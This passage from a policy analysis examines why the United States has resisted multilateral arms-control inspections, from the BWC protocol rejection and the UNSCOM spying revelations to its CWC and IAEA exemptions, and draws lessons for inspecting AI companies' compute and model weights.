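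The government largely agreed with the companies. Roger Majak of the Commerce Department told the House subcommittee that the United States, like PhRMA, wanted a majority of the treaty organization's executive council to approve any challenge investigation before it began. Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Majak also said that the United States did not support routine or random visits. But in Ward's recollection, Washington eventually accepted random visits to declared sites.

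These protections probably helped defeat the protocol, even though PhRMA had not asked for that. They let companies hide more from visitors, so the visitors were likely to learn less, and officials could more easily argue that the visits were useless.

At his press conference on the day of the rejection, Mahley said, "I would not attribute our decision to lobbying by the pharmaceutical industry" (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He said all the agencies had judged whether the protocol would meet their security aims at an acceptable cost, and that the cost to the industry was only one component.

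An official in his position would probably have said this whether or not it was true, but other evidence supports him. PhRMA had accepted challenge investigations, while the administration rejected the whole protocol, including those investigations. Rosenberg reports that the industry's associations had avoided taking a position on the chairman's text, though they may have said more in private.

Not everyone in the industry thought inspection would endanger secrets. Smithson had worked with a group of senior scientists from American drug companies who believed that skilled inspectors could tell a legitimate plant from a disguised weapons plant without learning trade secrets. They pointed out that Food and Drug Administration inspectors already arrive unannounced and look wherever they like. The group gave the 2001 draft a "D" because it allowed too few inspectors and too little time. But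 the scientists did not speak for their companies, whose representatives had a duty to shareholders to be more cautious.

The companies don't deserve most of the blame, because any industry will try to avoid a new burden, and the government must decide whether the burden is worth imposing. Rosenberg says that European drug companies, many of them part of the same multinationals, had worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol. If she is right, the desire to protect companies' secrets cannot fully explain the American position.

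### Agencies with their own secrets

Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, told the House subcommittee that inspectors might expose two kinds of government secrets. Some sites, including some national laboratories, do both biological research and unrelated secret work, so an inspector who came to see the biological research might also see the secret work. Biodefense research can also reveal which germs the country cannot yet detect or treat.

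On September 4, 2001, six weeks after the rejection, The New York Times reported three secret American projects. According to *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002), the government had built and tested a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet, set up a mock germ factory, and planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly made resistant to vaccine. The Pentagon said the work was defensive and therefore legal, but some experts thought it violated the BWC. The government had reportedly left the projects out of its voluntary annual declarations to the United Nations.

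No published document shows the Defense Department or the CIA citing these projects as a reason to reject the protocol, but many people suspected that the United States rejected it to protect this kind of work. Both agencies had a motive, and the exemptions that American negotiators demanded for biodefense sites are consistent with it. However, the chairman's text already exempted many defense sites, which should have reduced the risk to such work.

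The agencies disagreed. Ward describes a struggle from 1995 to 2000 between officials who wanted to copy the CWC and others who thought biology was too different from chemistry and wanted only limited declarations, strong challenge investigations and a small organization. American policy started near the second position and moved toward a mix of the two. Rosenberg blames the Clinton White House for leaving the decisions to midlevel officials, whose disputes kept the United States from leading the talks.

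### Rosenberg against Ward

Shortly before the official announcement, Rosenberg wrote that officials had encouraged companies to criticize the protocol and then used that criticism to hide their own concerns. She believed the real motive was ideological, since people in the new administration saw arms control treaties as limits on American freedom of action.

Ward argues that the talks would have failed whatever the United States did. Russia, which he believed was still working on germ weapons, wanted the protocol to specify quantities of germs that any country could hold without suspicion. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted it to abolish the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which governments coordinate controls on exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the old draft. Because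 the talks required consensus, any of these countries could have blocked an agreement.

Ward makes a good case that the world might never have gotten a useful protocol, but he does not fully explain why Washington moved first. If Iran and Russia were about to wreck the talks, the United States could have waited and let them take the blame. One possible reason, he suggests, is that Western governments might have given in to the other side's demands to save the negotiations.

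By July, the other countries may have been more willing to agree than he thought. In *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, Whitehair and Brugger quote an official who said the United States was the only country at the last session that did not support the protocol. But governments could easily support it if they expected the United States to reject it.

Rosenberg's evidence about motives is thin, and later events do not fit her explanation well. Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion as the Bush administration. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council, replied that the Clinton administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Nobody can settle that dispute, but in 2009 the Obama administration, which was much friendlier to arms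 control, also declined to revive the talks. Ellen Tauscher of the State Department said a binding protocol would not achieve "meaningful verification or greater security".

In the BWPP discussion, VERTIC, a research group in London, noted that the Obama administration did not mention trade secrets. Either the officials who advise presidents on germ weapons held a view that outlasted the Bush administration, or the technical argument against the protocol was right. Either way, the drug companies seem less important than their critics supposed. The companies narrowed what American negotiators would accept, but the evidence suggests that the agencies made the decision for their own reasons.

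### Why the chemical industry helped

Chemical companies also had trade secrets, yet they helped write the CWC's inspection rules and then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. Klotz and colleagues note that the industry helped develop the treaty's rules on managed access, which negotiators later copied almost word for word into the draft BWC protocol. A report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), written with drug industry scientists, presented the chemical companies as a model for the drug industry.

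Part of the difference was money. According to the CBW Conventions Bulletin (2007), the CWC restricts its members' trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, mainly to give those countries a reason to join. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby, warned that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty. The BWC protocol had only guidelines on exports, so drug companies would have lost little if the United States stayed out.

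Chemical and biological companies also had different kinds of secrets. Majak told the House subcommittee that much information about chemical production was already public, and that a chemical plant's remaining secrets often lay in one catalyst or technique, which was fairly easy to hide. A biological company's secret may be a living organism, and an inspector who took a sample could grow as much of it as a competitor wanted. Congress had made a similar point in a 1999 bill, warning that the loss of one strain of bacteria could cost a company billions of dollars.

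Sampling made this a serious worry, but the chairman's text banned sampling during random visits. The remaining risk was that visitors would learn something from looking around. The chemical companies' experience was encouraging. Congress's auditors asked the first seven American chemical companies to receive OPCW inspectors how the visits had gone, and all seven said they had protected their secrets. None had suffered bad publicity. The companies that reported their costs had spent between about $6,000 and $107,000, although they calculated costs differently.

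Trial inspections might have shown whether biological plants could do as well. American officials and many other governments had practiced inspections while negotiating the CWC. For the BWC, the United States held two trials, in 1995 and 1996, and concluded that losing information was a problem, according to VERTIC. Britain found in its own trials that managed access could deal with this problem. By Rosenberg's count, other countries reported 12 trial visits during the talks, and each time they concluded that visits would be useful and that hosts could protect confidential information. Governments that wanted a protocol ran most of these trials, so their results may have been too optimistic, but the American government did little to check them.

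In November 1999 Congress called for more trials. By September 2000 the Commerce Department had nearly arranged one at a private plant, but the plant changed owners and the new ones were less willing. The United States therefore entered the last year of negotiations having held only its two early trials.

The chemical companies had also worked with negotiators for years before the text was final, so they could fix what bothered them. The effect of this early involvement is hard to separate from the companies' motives, because those that stand to lose exports have good reason to get involved early. PhRMA was not shut out of the later talks either, as the Commerce Department often consulted its own industry advisory group.

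The Pentagon also had less to lose from the CWC because the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons. By the end of August 2000, Pentagon sites had hosted 270 inspections, visits and rotations of resident monitors under the treaty. Koch said none had exposed sensitive information, as far as the department knew.

### The Pentagon, the laboratories and fissile material

In July 2004 the United States announced that nobody could effectively verify a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons. The secrets at issue belonged mostly to the government and its contractors, and no drug company had anything at stake, so the announcement is a better test of the defense establishment's influence than the BWC protocol.

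The United States had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium for weapons in the late 1980s. A treaty banning new production would have required it to give up almost nothing, so inspection was the main burden. Inspectors would have wanted to visit plants that had once made weapons material, and perhaps to check that uranium set aside for the Navy was not going into bombs. American submarines and aircraft carriers run on highly enriched uranium, and the design of their fuel is secret. In 2006 the administration proposed a treaty without international inspections, leaving each country to monitor the others by its own means.

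VERTIC questioned the reasoning behind this position because many critics of fissile material verification support the IAEA's safeguards, even though those safeguards cannot prove compliance conclusively either. The safeguards would probably also be the model for the new treaty.

The decision is consistent with the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories protecting their secrets, but it does not prove that they caused it. The administration did not publish its policy review, so outsiders can't tell whose objections counted most. The Obama administration also resumed support for verification in 2009, although the Navy's fuel was as secret as before. If the agencies had strongly opposed inspections, they would probably have fought harder to keep the new president from endorsing them. However, Obama kept his predecessor's policy on germ weapons.

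The weapons laboratories have not always resisted foreign visitors. In 1988 their scientists took part in joint measurements of nuclear tests in Nevada and Kazakhstan, which gave them useful access to a Soviet test site. Mahley saw no comparable benefit in the BWC protocol, because he expected visits abroad to produce information that had no security purpose for the United States.

### When companies and agencies would agree

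If this account is right, the United States will accept inspection when the companies and agencies that would receive the inspectors gain more from the agreement than they risk. They might gain access to a rival's sites, as with Soviet missile plants, or keep their access to foreign markets, as with chemicals. Managed access can reduce the risk, but it gives nobody a reason to want the agreement. A company or laboratory with nothing to hide should mind foreign inspectors very little, whereas sovereigntists would still object to them.

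An AI company's position would be closer to a drug company's than to a chemical company's. Someone who leaves with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, has the product and can run it anywhere. We therefore expect AI companies to resist any inspector who could copy files, and to be more open to one who could only count chips or read a meter. They might even lobby for inspection if countries outside the agreement could not buy advanced chips or sell AI services to its members.

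The agencies could still refuse inspections after the companies had agreed. If a data center did both secret work for the Pentagon and ordinary commercial work, officials would probably try to keep inspectors out of the whole building. Koch had a similar worry about laboratories that mixed biology with other defense research. Putting the two kinds of work in separate buildings would make it easier for both the company and the Pentagon to accept inspections.

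## Fear of spying by inspectors and the UNSCOM revelations

Inspectors may learn things unrelated to the agreement they are checking and pass them to people who have no right to know. A chemist who sees which pipes feed which tank may work out how a company makes its product. Someone with military training may notice where the guards stand and where the power lines enter, which would help in planning a break-in or an air strike. A sample taken to test for one substance can reveal others, and a receiver in an inspector's luggage can pick up a site's radio traffic. Inspectors also meet the staff, and an intelligence service may try to recruit an engineer who complains to them about money.

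The information could go to the inspector's own government or to a competitor. Even if the inspectors are honest, another government could steal it by breaking into the inspectorate's computers. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car full of equipment for hacking wireless networks next to the OPCW's headquarters.

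American officials had good reason to take this danger seriously, because in the 1990s the United States collected intelligence through an inspectorate itself.

### How UNSCOM came to depend on intelligence services

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War. Its job was to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometers, and to help the IAEA do the same with Iraq's nuclear program. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until the Council was satisfied that Iraq had disarmed.

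Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, says in Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000) that he expected a quick technical job but changed his mind after a confrontation in June 1991. Satellite intelligence had led a team to a suspected nuclear site, where Iraqi guards refused to let it in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of trucks leaving from the back. Their colleagues chased it by car until armed Iraqis got out and started shooting.

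UNSCOM could not search a hostile country without help from governments. The United States leased it a U-2 reconnaissance plane with an American pilot. The pilot was formally under UNSCOM's command so that Iraq could not treat him as a spy if it shot him down. Governments also lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. Many of the staff came from defense or intelligence agencies. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekeus, acknowledged this in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam*: "You don't get weapons experts from the public health or social security ministry."

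Each expert signed a contract promising not to pass information to their own government. Ekeus thought most kept the promise. Butler told Frontline that of course they would brief their governments when they went home, whether Russian, French or American. He also told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that he knew some of his staff were reporting home while they still worked for him, and added that he did not mean the Americans.

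### Listening to Saddam Hussein's guards

In 1995 a senior defector, Hussein Kamel, revealed much more about how Iraq hid its weapons. UNSCOM came to believe that the units moving weapons to hide them from inspectors also protected Saddam Hussein and used the same coded radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened to those frequencies to find the weapons would therefore also hear about Saddam's security.

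*Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, by Klevnas, reproduces a Washington Post article of January 8, 1999, by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman, on how UNSCOM eavesdropped on Iraqi communications. Scott Ritter, an American inspector and former Marine intelligence officer, suggested on a trip to Israel that Israeli intelligence lend UNSCOM commercial radio scanners and recorders. Ekeus approved the plan in 1996. Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The recordings included warnings that a team was on its way and orders to hide things. The decoding took too long for the inspectors to catch anyone, but they learned how Iraq's system of concealment worked.

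Ekeus says he insisted on a multinational operation without an American lead. In March 1998, however, the United States took over and replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA) at Fort Meade, Maryland. American officials let only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, see the results. The NSA supplied partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied complete ones. Some UNSCOM officials suspected that the United States was withholding material, and at one point American officials invited them to Fort Meade to look at the raw intercepts.

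### What Washington admitted

The Boston Globe and The Washington Post broke the story on January 6, 1999, less than three weeks after American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. The Globe's article, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), described an operation that let American agents listen to the units protecting Saddam.

In one of the first official replies, the State Department's spokesman said that, as he understood it, Washington had never worked with UNSCOM staff to gather intelligence in order to weaken Saddam's government. Lippman and Goshko (1999) pointed out in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that this left open the possibility that a hunt for weapons had also produced intelligence Washington could use for itself. Butler was blunter, saying, "We have never conducted spying for anybody."

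Within a day, American officials confirmed that this was roughly what had happened. They said they had given UNSCOM whatever was relevant to its work and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilize Saddam. They called the extra intelligence a bonus, said it had proved of little value, and blamed Iraq for giving the same people both jobs. They also pointed out that UNSCOM had asked for the equipment and that UN resolutions called on governments to help the commission.

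This was a reasonable defense of the original plan. Ekeus had approved it, and he says he explained its side effects to Security Council members in early 1997. The defense is less convincing for the period after March 1998, when only the Americans knew what the intercepts contained and UNSCOM had to trust them to decide what was relevant.

### What remains alleged

On March 2, 1999, the Post reported a second operation. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and in 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to its Baghdad office. According to the newspaper's unnamed American sources, the technicians hid antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains that this was worse than the radio scanners because UNSCOM did not know about the antennas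 and their purpose had nothing to do with banned weapons.

The Clinton administration would neither confirm nor deny the second operation. Butler and Ekeus said they had known nothing about it. Ekeus later told the Yale interviewer that he could not say whether such an undercover operation had taken place, but that it would have been "stupid beyond belief". BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002) reported that in July 2002 he accused the United States and other countries of manipulating the inspections, and the Americans of looking for information on Saddam's whereabouts.

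Ritter, who resigned in August 1998, made broader claims. He said Washington had pressured Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control the intercepts alone. American officials said the automatic equipment was safer for inspectors than carrying scanners. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, Ritter also wrote that a team that included nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organized it. He did not prove all of this, and a White House spokesman denied that any intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used for regime change.

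Butler called Ritter a fabricator. His best example was a meeting with Secretary of State Madeleine Albright in Bahrain, which Ritter had described and Butler said never took place. In *Ambassador Richard Butler*, an interview by Sutterlin (2001), Butler also complained that Ritter had once insisted Iraq was hiding weapons but now said it had been disarmed since 1995. Ritter's later view held up better than Butler's, since American searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, but that does not confirm Ritter's account of the CIA.

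Some people also suspect that the Pentagon used the inspectors' information to help choose the targets for Desert Fox. The bombs hit the headquarters of several organizations that UNSCOM had been studying and the home of the man who ran the concealment effort. Butler doubted that the Pentagon would have relied on UNSCOM for this, given its other sources, and nobody has shown that it did.

The allegation about the antennas matters most for other inspectorates, and it is probably true. The Post cited documents as well as officials, its January reporting had turned out to be right, and the White House declined to deny the story. If the allegation is true, the head of an inspectorate can be honest and careful and still not know that one of its members is using it to spy.

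### The end of UNSCOM

Vest and Madsen (1999) wrote that the revelations "ultimately killed UNSCOM". Judging by the dates, the revelations ended an organization whose work Iraq had already stopped. Iraq banned inspections on August 5, 1998, and the monitoring of known sites on October 31, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before the bombing, and never went back. Russia, China and France already wanted a softer approach to Iraq.

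The revelations made it much harder to send UNSCOM back to Iraq. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and in December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

### Two lessons that pull against each other

American officials learned from UNSCOM that a member government can use an inspectorate as cover for spying, because their own agencies had just done it in Iraq. A foreign service might do the same in Nevada or California. But at most, UNSCOM gave a better argument to people who already distrusted inspectorates. It cannot have created American opposition to inspection at home, because American delegates were already voicing doubts about BWC inspections in 1995, the year before the first intercepts.

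UNSCOM was also a poor model of an inspection in the United States. Iraq had lost a war and could not refuse individual inspectors or keep their aircraft out. Ekeus contrasted this with ordinary IAEA inspections of the time, in which the host approved inspectors in advance and inspectors visited only the sites the host had declared. An American host would have far more control than Iraq did over who came in and what they carried.

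Other governments learned to distrust inspectors whom Washington favors. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, said that Saddam's fear of inspectors passing targets to foreign intelligence agencies was valid (IAEA Bulletin, 2004). *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) reported that UN officials were already worried in January 1999 that the scandal would damage other disarmament work.

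A government that distrusts an inspectorate will want its own people on the staff. Butler says Russia insisted on placing Russians in his office to watch him, and that he accepted one. If an international body inspected AI companies, China would have the same reason to demand Chinese staff, the inspectors American officials would least want in an American data center.

### How UNMOVIC tried to fix the problem

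Blix's plan for the new commission, UNMOVIC, changed who employed the inspectors (United Nations, 2000). Most of the staff would be UN employees on UN salaries, whom Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids to seek or receive instructions from any government. Outside specialists could join a team only after UNMOVIC had trained them and given them a UN contract. The chairman could accept government-paid experts only in special circumstances.

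The plan also allowed only the chairman and a single office to receive intelligence directly from governments. The head of that office would judge whether it was useful and share sensitive items only with the chairman and people the chairman named. The commission could not give governments intelligence in return, although the office could ask a government to clarify a tip or tell it what information would be helpful. Blix told the intelligence agencies that their reward would be the discovery of the weapons, and that he would not give them new data in exchange for their help.

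Ekeus doubted that the staffing change meant much. He said in *Shifting Priorities* (Scoblic and Rice 2000) that UNSCOM's experts had signed contracts with the same obligations as other UN field staff. He was right about the formal duties, but an expert on loan returns to a ministry that controls his next promotion, so paying inspectors a UN salary probably does reduce the temptation to pass information to their governments. Some temptation remains, because UN employees also have home countries and later careers.

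UNMOVIC worked in Iraq only from November 2002 until the invasion in March 2003, too briefly to judge its rules. Those rules could not protect it from spying by outsiders. MacAskill reports in *Blix* that Blix later told The Guardian he suspected the United States of bugging his office and his home in New York. He went to a restaurant or into the street to discuss anything sensitive.

### Precautions at American sites

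The Pentagon set up a program in 1990 to prepare its own sites for foreign inspectors. According to *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program* (1999), its members include the CIA, the FBI and the Energy and Commerce departments, and it trains staff, assesses each site's security and helps workers there prepare. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.10* (2009) extends this help to contractors.

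A standard clause in defense contracts requires the contractor to let Pentagon officials look for weaknesses before any IAEA inspector arrives (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The officials then decide whether the site needs more security or whether to keep the IAEA out under the national security exclusion. If they let the IAEA in, the contractor must use managed access to protect the secret work.

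During a visit, the hosts cover equipment, clear desks, turn off screens and plan a route that avoids sensitive rooms. Escorts stay with the inspectors and answer their questions, or decide who should. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency provides such escorts and has a counterintelligence office. That office's duties include treaty work, briefings and debriefings, and searches for listening devices, according to Intelligence Community News' *DTRA posts RFP for security and counterintelligence operations support services*. Under the INF Treaty, the host could also examine the inspectors' equipment to make sure it did only what the treaty allowed.

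The United States can also reject individual inspectors, as the president may do under the law that implements the CWC. This keeps out people whom American intelligence already suspects, but it is less useful against an unknown agent or an honest expert whose government will question her later. If the United States rejects people too freely, other countries will start rejecting American inspectors.

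As far as anyone can tell, these precautions worked. Neither the Pentagon nor the first chemical companies to receive OPCW inspectors reported losing any secrets. American officials also admitted Soviet inspectors to Utah despite having good reason to expect intelligence officers among them, so the fear of spying made inspection more expensive but did not prevent it.

But companies and agencies can report only the losses they notice. If the Post was right about the antennas, a spying operation inside UNSCOM's equipment went on for about three years without UNSCOM's chairmen finding out. The good results also come from sites where inspectors had narrow rights. The team in Utah measured trucks, and its hosts did not have to explain how to make a rocket motor.

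The same precautions can hide a violation. In June 1996 Ekeus gave Iraq special rules for sensitive sites, which limited the number of inspectors and made them wait for a senior Iraqi official. Butler said one team waited at the front gate while trucks carried documents and materials out the back. At some sites, three people had to inspect ten square kilometers. An American company would want rules like these to protect its secrets, and a foreign government would suspect it of using them as Iraq did.

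### What an inspector could take from an AI company

A spy who learned the dimensions of a missile stage in Utah would still have needed a factory, the right propellant and years of testing to build one. Someone who steals an AI model needs only chips to run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

To copy a model's weights, visitors would need a connection to the right machine and a way past its security. Even then, copying a terabyte at 100 megabytes per second would take nearly three hours. A company could make this kind of theft very difficult by taking away visitors' devices, disabling unused ports and never leaving anyone alone with a server. An inspector would probably have more success recruiting an employee who already had access.

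Training methods are harder to protect because a person can remember them. A developer may need months and a great deal of computing power to learn that one way of preparing data works and another fails. An inspector who overhears that result can repeat it in two sentences, and searching inspectors as they leave would not prevent this. Drug companies worried similarly about visitors who understood their equipment, but their most valuable secret was often a living organism, which an inspector would have had to take out of the building.

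The inspectors best able to check a training run would also learn the most from a careless remark by a company's staff. They would have to be AI experts, and most AI experts have worked for a developer or a government, or would like to. UNSCOM had the same difficulty with weapons experts. The inspection body could bar its staff from joining a competitor of the companies they had inspected for some years after they left, but this would be difficult to enforce in another country.

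How much an inspector has to see depends on what the agreement limits. Under New START, covers could hide the design of the warheads because inspectors only needed to count the warheads. An agreement that limited computing power could work similarly. Inspectors would count chips or read a power meter in a data center, where many of the staff may know little about how the company trains its models. The number of chips is useful to a rival, but a government that signed such an agreement would have decided to reveal it.

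An agreement banning certain kinds of training would be much harder to verify without giving away secrets. To tell whether a company was running a forbidden experiment, inspectors might have to read its code, look at its data and question its researchers. Hiding the code to protect the company's secrets would also hide the evidence inspectors needed.

Replacing inspectors with monitoring devices would reduce the risk of overheard conversations, but the antennas in Iraq were reportedly hidden in monitoring equipment. A device attached to data center servers could collect more intelligence than any inspector, because it would stay there all day and might be close to the model weights. American officials would therefore want to take apart any device that another country had helped to build, and China would have the same reason to take apart an American one.

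## Great-power position and the double standard

One explanation is that the United States resists multilateral inspection because it is powerful enough to do so, and that any other country in its position would do the same. Two rivals that fear each other's spies may still agree to inspections, because each wants to see what the other is hiding. A much stronger country has less need of such a bargain, because it can press weaker countries to admit inspectors, learn what it wants from its own satellites and agents, and keep its own sites closed.

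People often run three ideas together here:

- American exceptionalism is the belief that the United States differs from other nations and has a special mission in the world.
- Exemptionalism is the practice of supporting international rules while seeking exemption from them for oneself.
- The structural claim is that any dominant state asks for rules it need not follow, whatever its people believe about themselves.

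A country can believe it has a mission to lead without exempting itself from inspection. A president who thinks the United States has such a mission might open American plants first, to set an example. A government without that belief might still exempt itself, simply because it wants to keep its secrets and nobody can stop it.

### What each idea leaves unexplained

Ignatieff, in *American Exceptionalism and Human Rights*, tried to explain why the United States is "simultaneously a leader and an outlier". The country promoted the main human rights treaties but took nearly forty years to ratify the Genocide Convention. When it joined the treaty on civil and political rights, it exempted itself from the ban on executing juvenile offenders. Ignatieff called this exemptionalism and distinguished it from isolationism, since the same US administrations worked closely with other countries on AIDS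 and religious freedom.

Calling the United States exemptionalist describes its conduct but doesn't explain it. Jorgensen (2019) complains in *America's 'Exceptional' International Law Policy* that legal scholars use "exceptionalism" for both the beliefs of officials and the policies that result, so using the term may only restate that American policy is different. Saying that the United States rejected the BWC protocol because of its exemptionalism has the same problem.

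In *Universal Exceptionalism in International Law*, Bradford and Posner (2011) deny that the United States is exemptionalist. They define exemptionalism as the claim that rules should apply to every state except one, and they found no case in which the United States had explicitly argued this. In their view, the United States proposes universal rules that suit it, as China and the European Union do. Because all states sometimes break the rules, Bradford and Posner conclude that either every state is exemptionalist or none is.

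Their definition may suit human rights law, but it works badly for inspection. The American version of the Additional Protocol contains an explicit exclusion that names the United States and that most other countries' versions lack.

The belief in a mission, unlike power alone, can explain why the United States built so many institutions that limit its freedom of action. Ignatieff points out that a country interested only in that freedom would hardly have done so. Ruggie, in *American Exceptionalism, Exemptionalism, and Global Governance*, writes that President Franklin Roosevelt had to overcome the isolationism of the 1930s to keep the country engaged abroad. Appealing to American ideals could help him do that. But if Americans see international rules as their own values exported, they may also think foreigners have nothing to teach them about keeping those rules.

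As Jorgensen notes, belief in American exceptionalism can therefore support international law or undermine it, which makes it a poor guide to any one decision. Donald Trump's presidency is a rough test of whether resistance to outside constraint depends on that belief. *Whither the "City Upon a Hill"?*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that Trump rejects American exceptionalism in favor of a nationalism based on wealth, military strength and ethnic identity. It also reports that in his first year he invoked exceptionalism less than half as often as the average president since the Second World War. Yet he left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the INF Treaty in 2019, so resistance to outside constraint evidently doesn't require belief in a special American mission.

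Jorgensen also writes that many American lawyers treat international law as a tool of policy and judge a rule by whether it works. This fits Ambassador Mahley's complaint that inspections under the BWC protocol would not catch cheats. But the law professor Richard Falk joked about the "miraculous" way one leading version of this approach agreed with American foreign policy. The lawyers may have been justifying what officials already wanted to do.

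Jack Goldsmith, one of Spiro's new sovereigntists, gave the structural explanation when he wrote that the United States declines to embrace human rights law "because it can". Jorgensen objects that power cannot explain why Americans disagree with one another. In 1999, President Clinton and the Republican senators who defeated the CTBT disagreed about the treaty although they represented the same superpower. American power also changed little in the ten months between the rejection of the BWC protocol and the president's request for consent to the Additional Protocol. Power may give a government the option to refuse, but these cases suggest that other factors determine when it does so.

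### The exemptions in American law

The clearest evidence of a double standard is in the U.S. law that implements the CWC. It lets the president refuse both routine and challenge inspections on national security grounds. The convention lets a host country protect secrets through managed access, but gives it no right to refuse a challenge inspection.

The U.S. Code also bans sending samples abroad, a second departure from the convention, which allows the OPCW to use laboratories it has approved in several countries. A government that suspected the United States of making chemical weapons would have to trust a test done on American soil. If Iran passed the same law, American officials would probably not be satisfied with a test done in Iran.

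The broadest exemption is the national security exclusion in the American version of the Additional Protocol. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval et al., 2009) explains that the United States can invoke it unilaterally, without giving the IAEA or other members a reason. The exclusion covers everything under the Defense Department, including contractors' plants. In theory, the United States could use it to block every visit under the protocol.

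Another clause lets the United States use managed access to protect national security. The standard text allows managed access only for safety and physical security, and to protect commercial secrets and information that could help spread nuclear weapons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that the United States had told the IAEA it would make "full and repeated use" of both provisions.

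### Was the access a gift?

Defenders reply that the United States never had a duty to accept safeguards, so it cannot have exempted itself from one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) do not have to admit the IAEA. In *22 USC 8101*, Congress found that American participation in the Additional Protocol is "completely voluntary".

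The United States offered to accept inspections because other countries wanted it to. In the 1960s, industrial countries such as Germany and Japan worried that inspections would cost their nuclear companies money and expose trade secrets, while American competitors would face neither problem. In 1967 President Johnson promised that the United States would accept the same safeguards on its civilian plants, and the Senate committee says this was critical to winning those countries over. During the talks on the Additional Protocol in the 1990s, countries without nuclear weapons again urged the United States to join them. By March 2004, 81 countries had signed, and the committee thought the American signature had persuaded many of them to sign early.

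This is a good defense of the nuclear exclusion, because a country that volunteers to open some of its buildings does not break a promise by keeping others closed. The history also counts against the simplest form of the structural claim. Germany and Japan were much weaker than the United States, but they still won a concession from it because they could refuse to sign treaties that Washington badly wanted.

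However, the defense takes the NPT's division of countries for granted. Bradford and Posner call this division a possible case of "collective exemptionalism", since five powerful countries may keep weapons that the other members give up. They add that the other countries were free not to join and received something in return. A supporter of the structural claim would answer that great powers do not need to break rules that they helped write to give themselves privileges.

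The reply doesn't work at all for chemical weapons, because the CWC has no special class of members that may keep them, and its inspection duties apply to all members. Tucker, in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, calls equal rights and obligations the "golden rule" of multilateral arms control. He also gives a practical reason for the rule, which is that if the United States wants to inspect biological plants in Russia and Iran, it has to accept the same inspections at home. The president's power to refuse a chemical inspection and the restriction on samples both depart from that rule.

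### What Moscow could offer

The Soviet Union could insist on reciprocal inspections because the United States wanted to see Soviet sites. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The Soviet Union was also far more secretive. The United States admitted a Soviet team to Utah in exchange for posting Americans at Votkinsk, where they could not otherwise have gone. Under START and New START, too, a government that stopped the other's visits would have lost its own.

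Satellites could not replace these inspections because they could count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. The SALT I freeze had needed no inspectors because it covered only launchers. This comparison supports the idea that Washington accepts inspection when it cannot learn enough in other ways. But the difference could also be due to the Soviet Union, which resisted inspection on its own territory until Mikhail Gorbachev changed its policy in the 1980s.

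Even with an equal rival, the United States asked for more access than it was ready to give. Early in 1987, American negotiators proposed that each side be allowed to inspect the other's suspected missile sites at short notice. The proposal carried little risk as long as the Soviet Union was likely to refuse. That summer the Soviet Union indicated that it would agree, and the Reagan administration then narrowed the proposal. Officials explained the change by saying that a complete ban on the missiles would be easier to verify, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had also begun to worry about Soviet visits to sensitive American plants.

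The IAEA could not offer Washington this kind of trade. The agency already had the right to inspect countries without nuclear weapons, whether or not the United States opened its own plants. Opening them could at most encourage more countries to sign the Additional Protocol. The United States also had its own intelligence, which even UN inspectors in Iraq had relied on. It therefore had a reason to offer the IAEA some access, but little reason to offer much.

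The United States had more to gain from the OPCW. By joining the CWC, it helped get international inspectors into Russia's chemical weapons sites, and it could request a challenge inspection in any member country. It accepted the treaty and added protections. Mahley expected the BWC protocol to produce no useful information about other countries, and the United States rejected it. The United States was generally more willing to host inspectors when it expected to learn or gain more.

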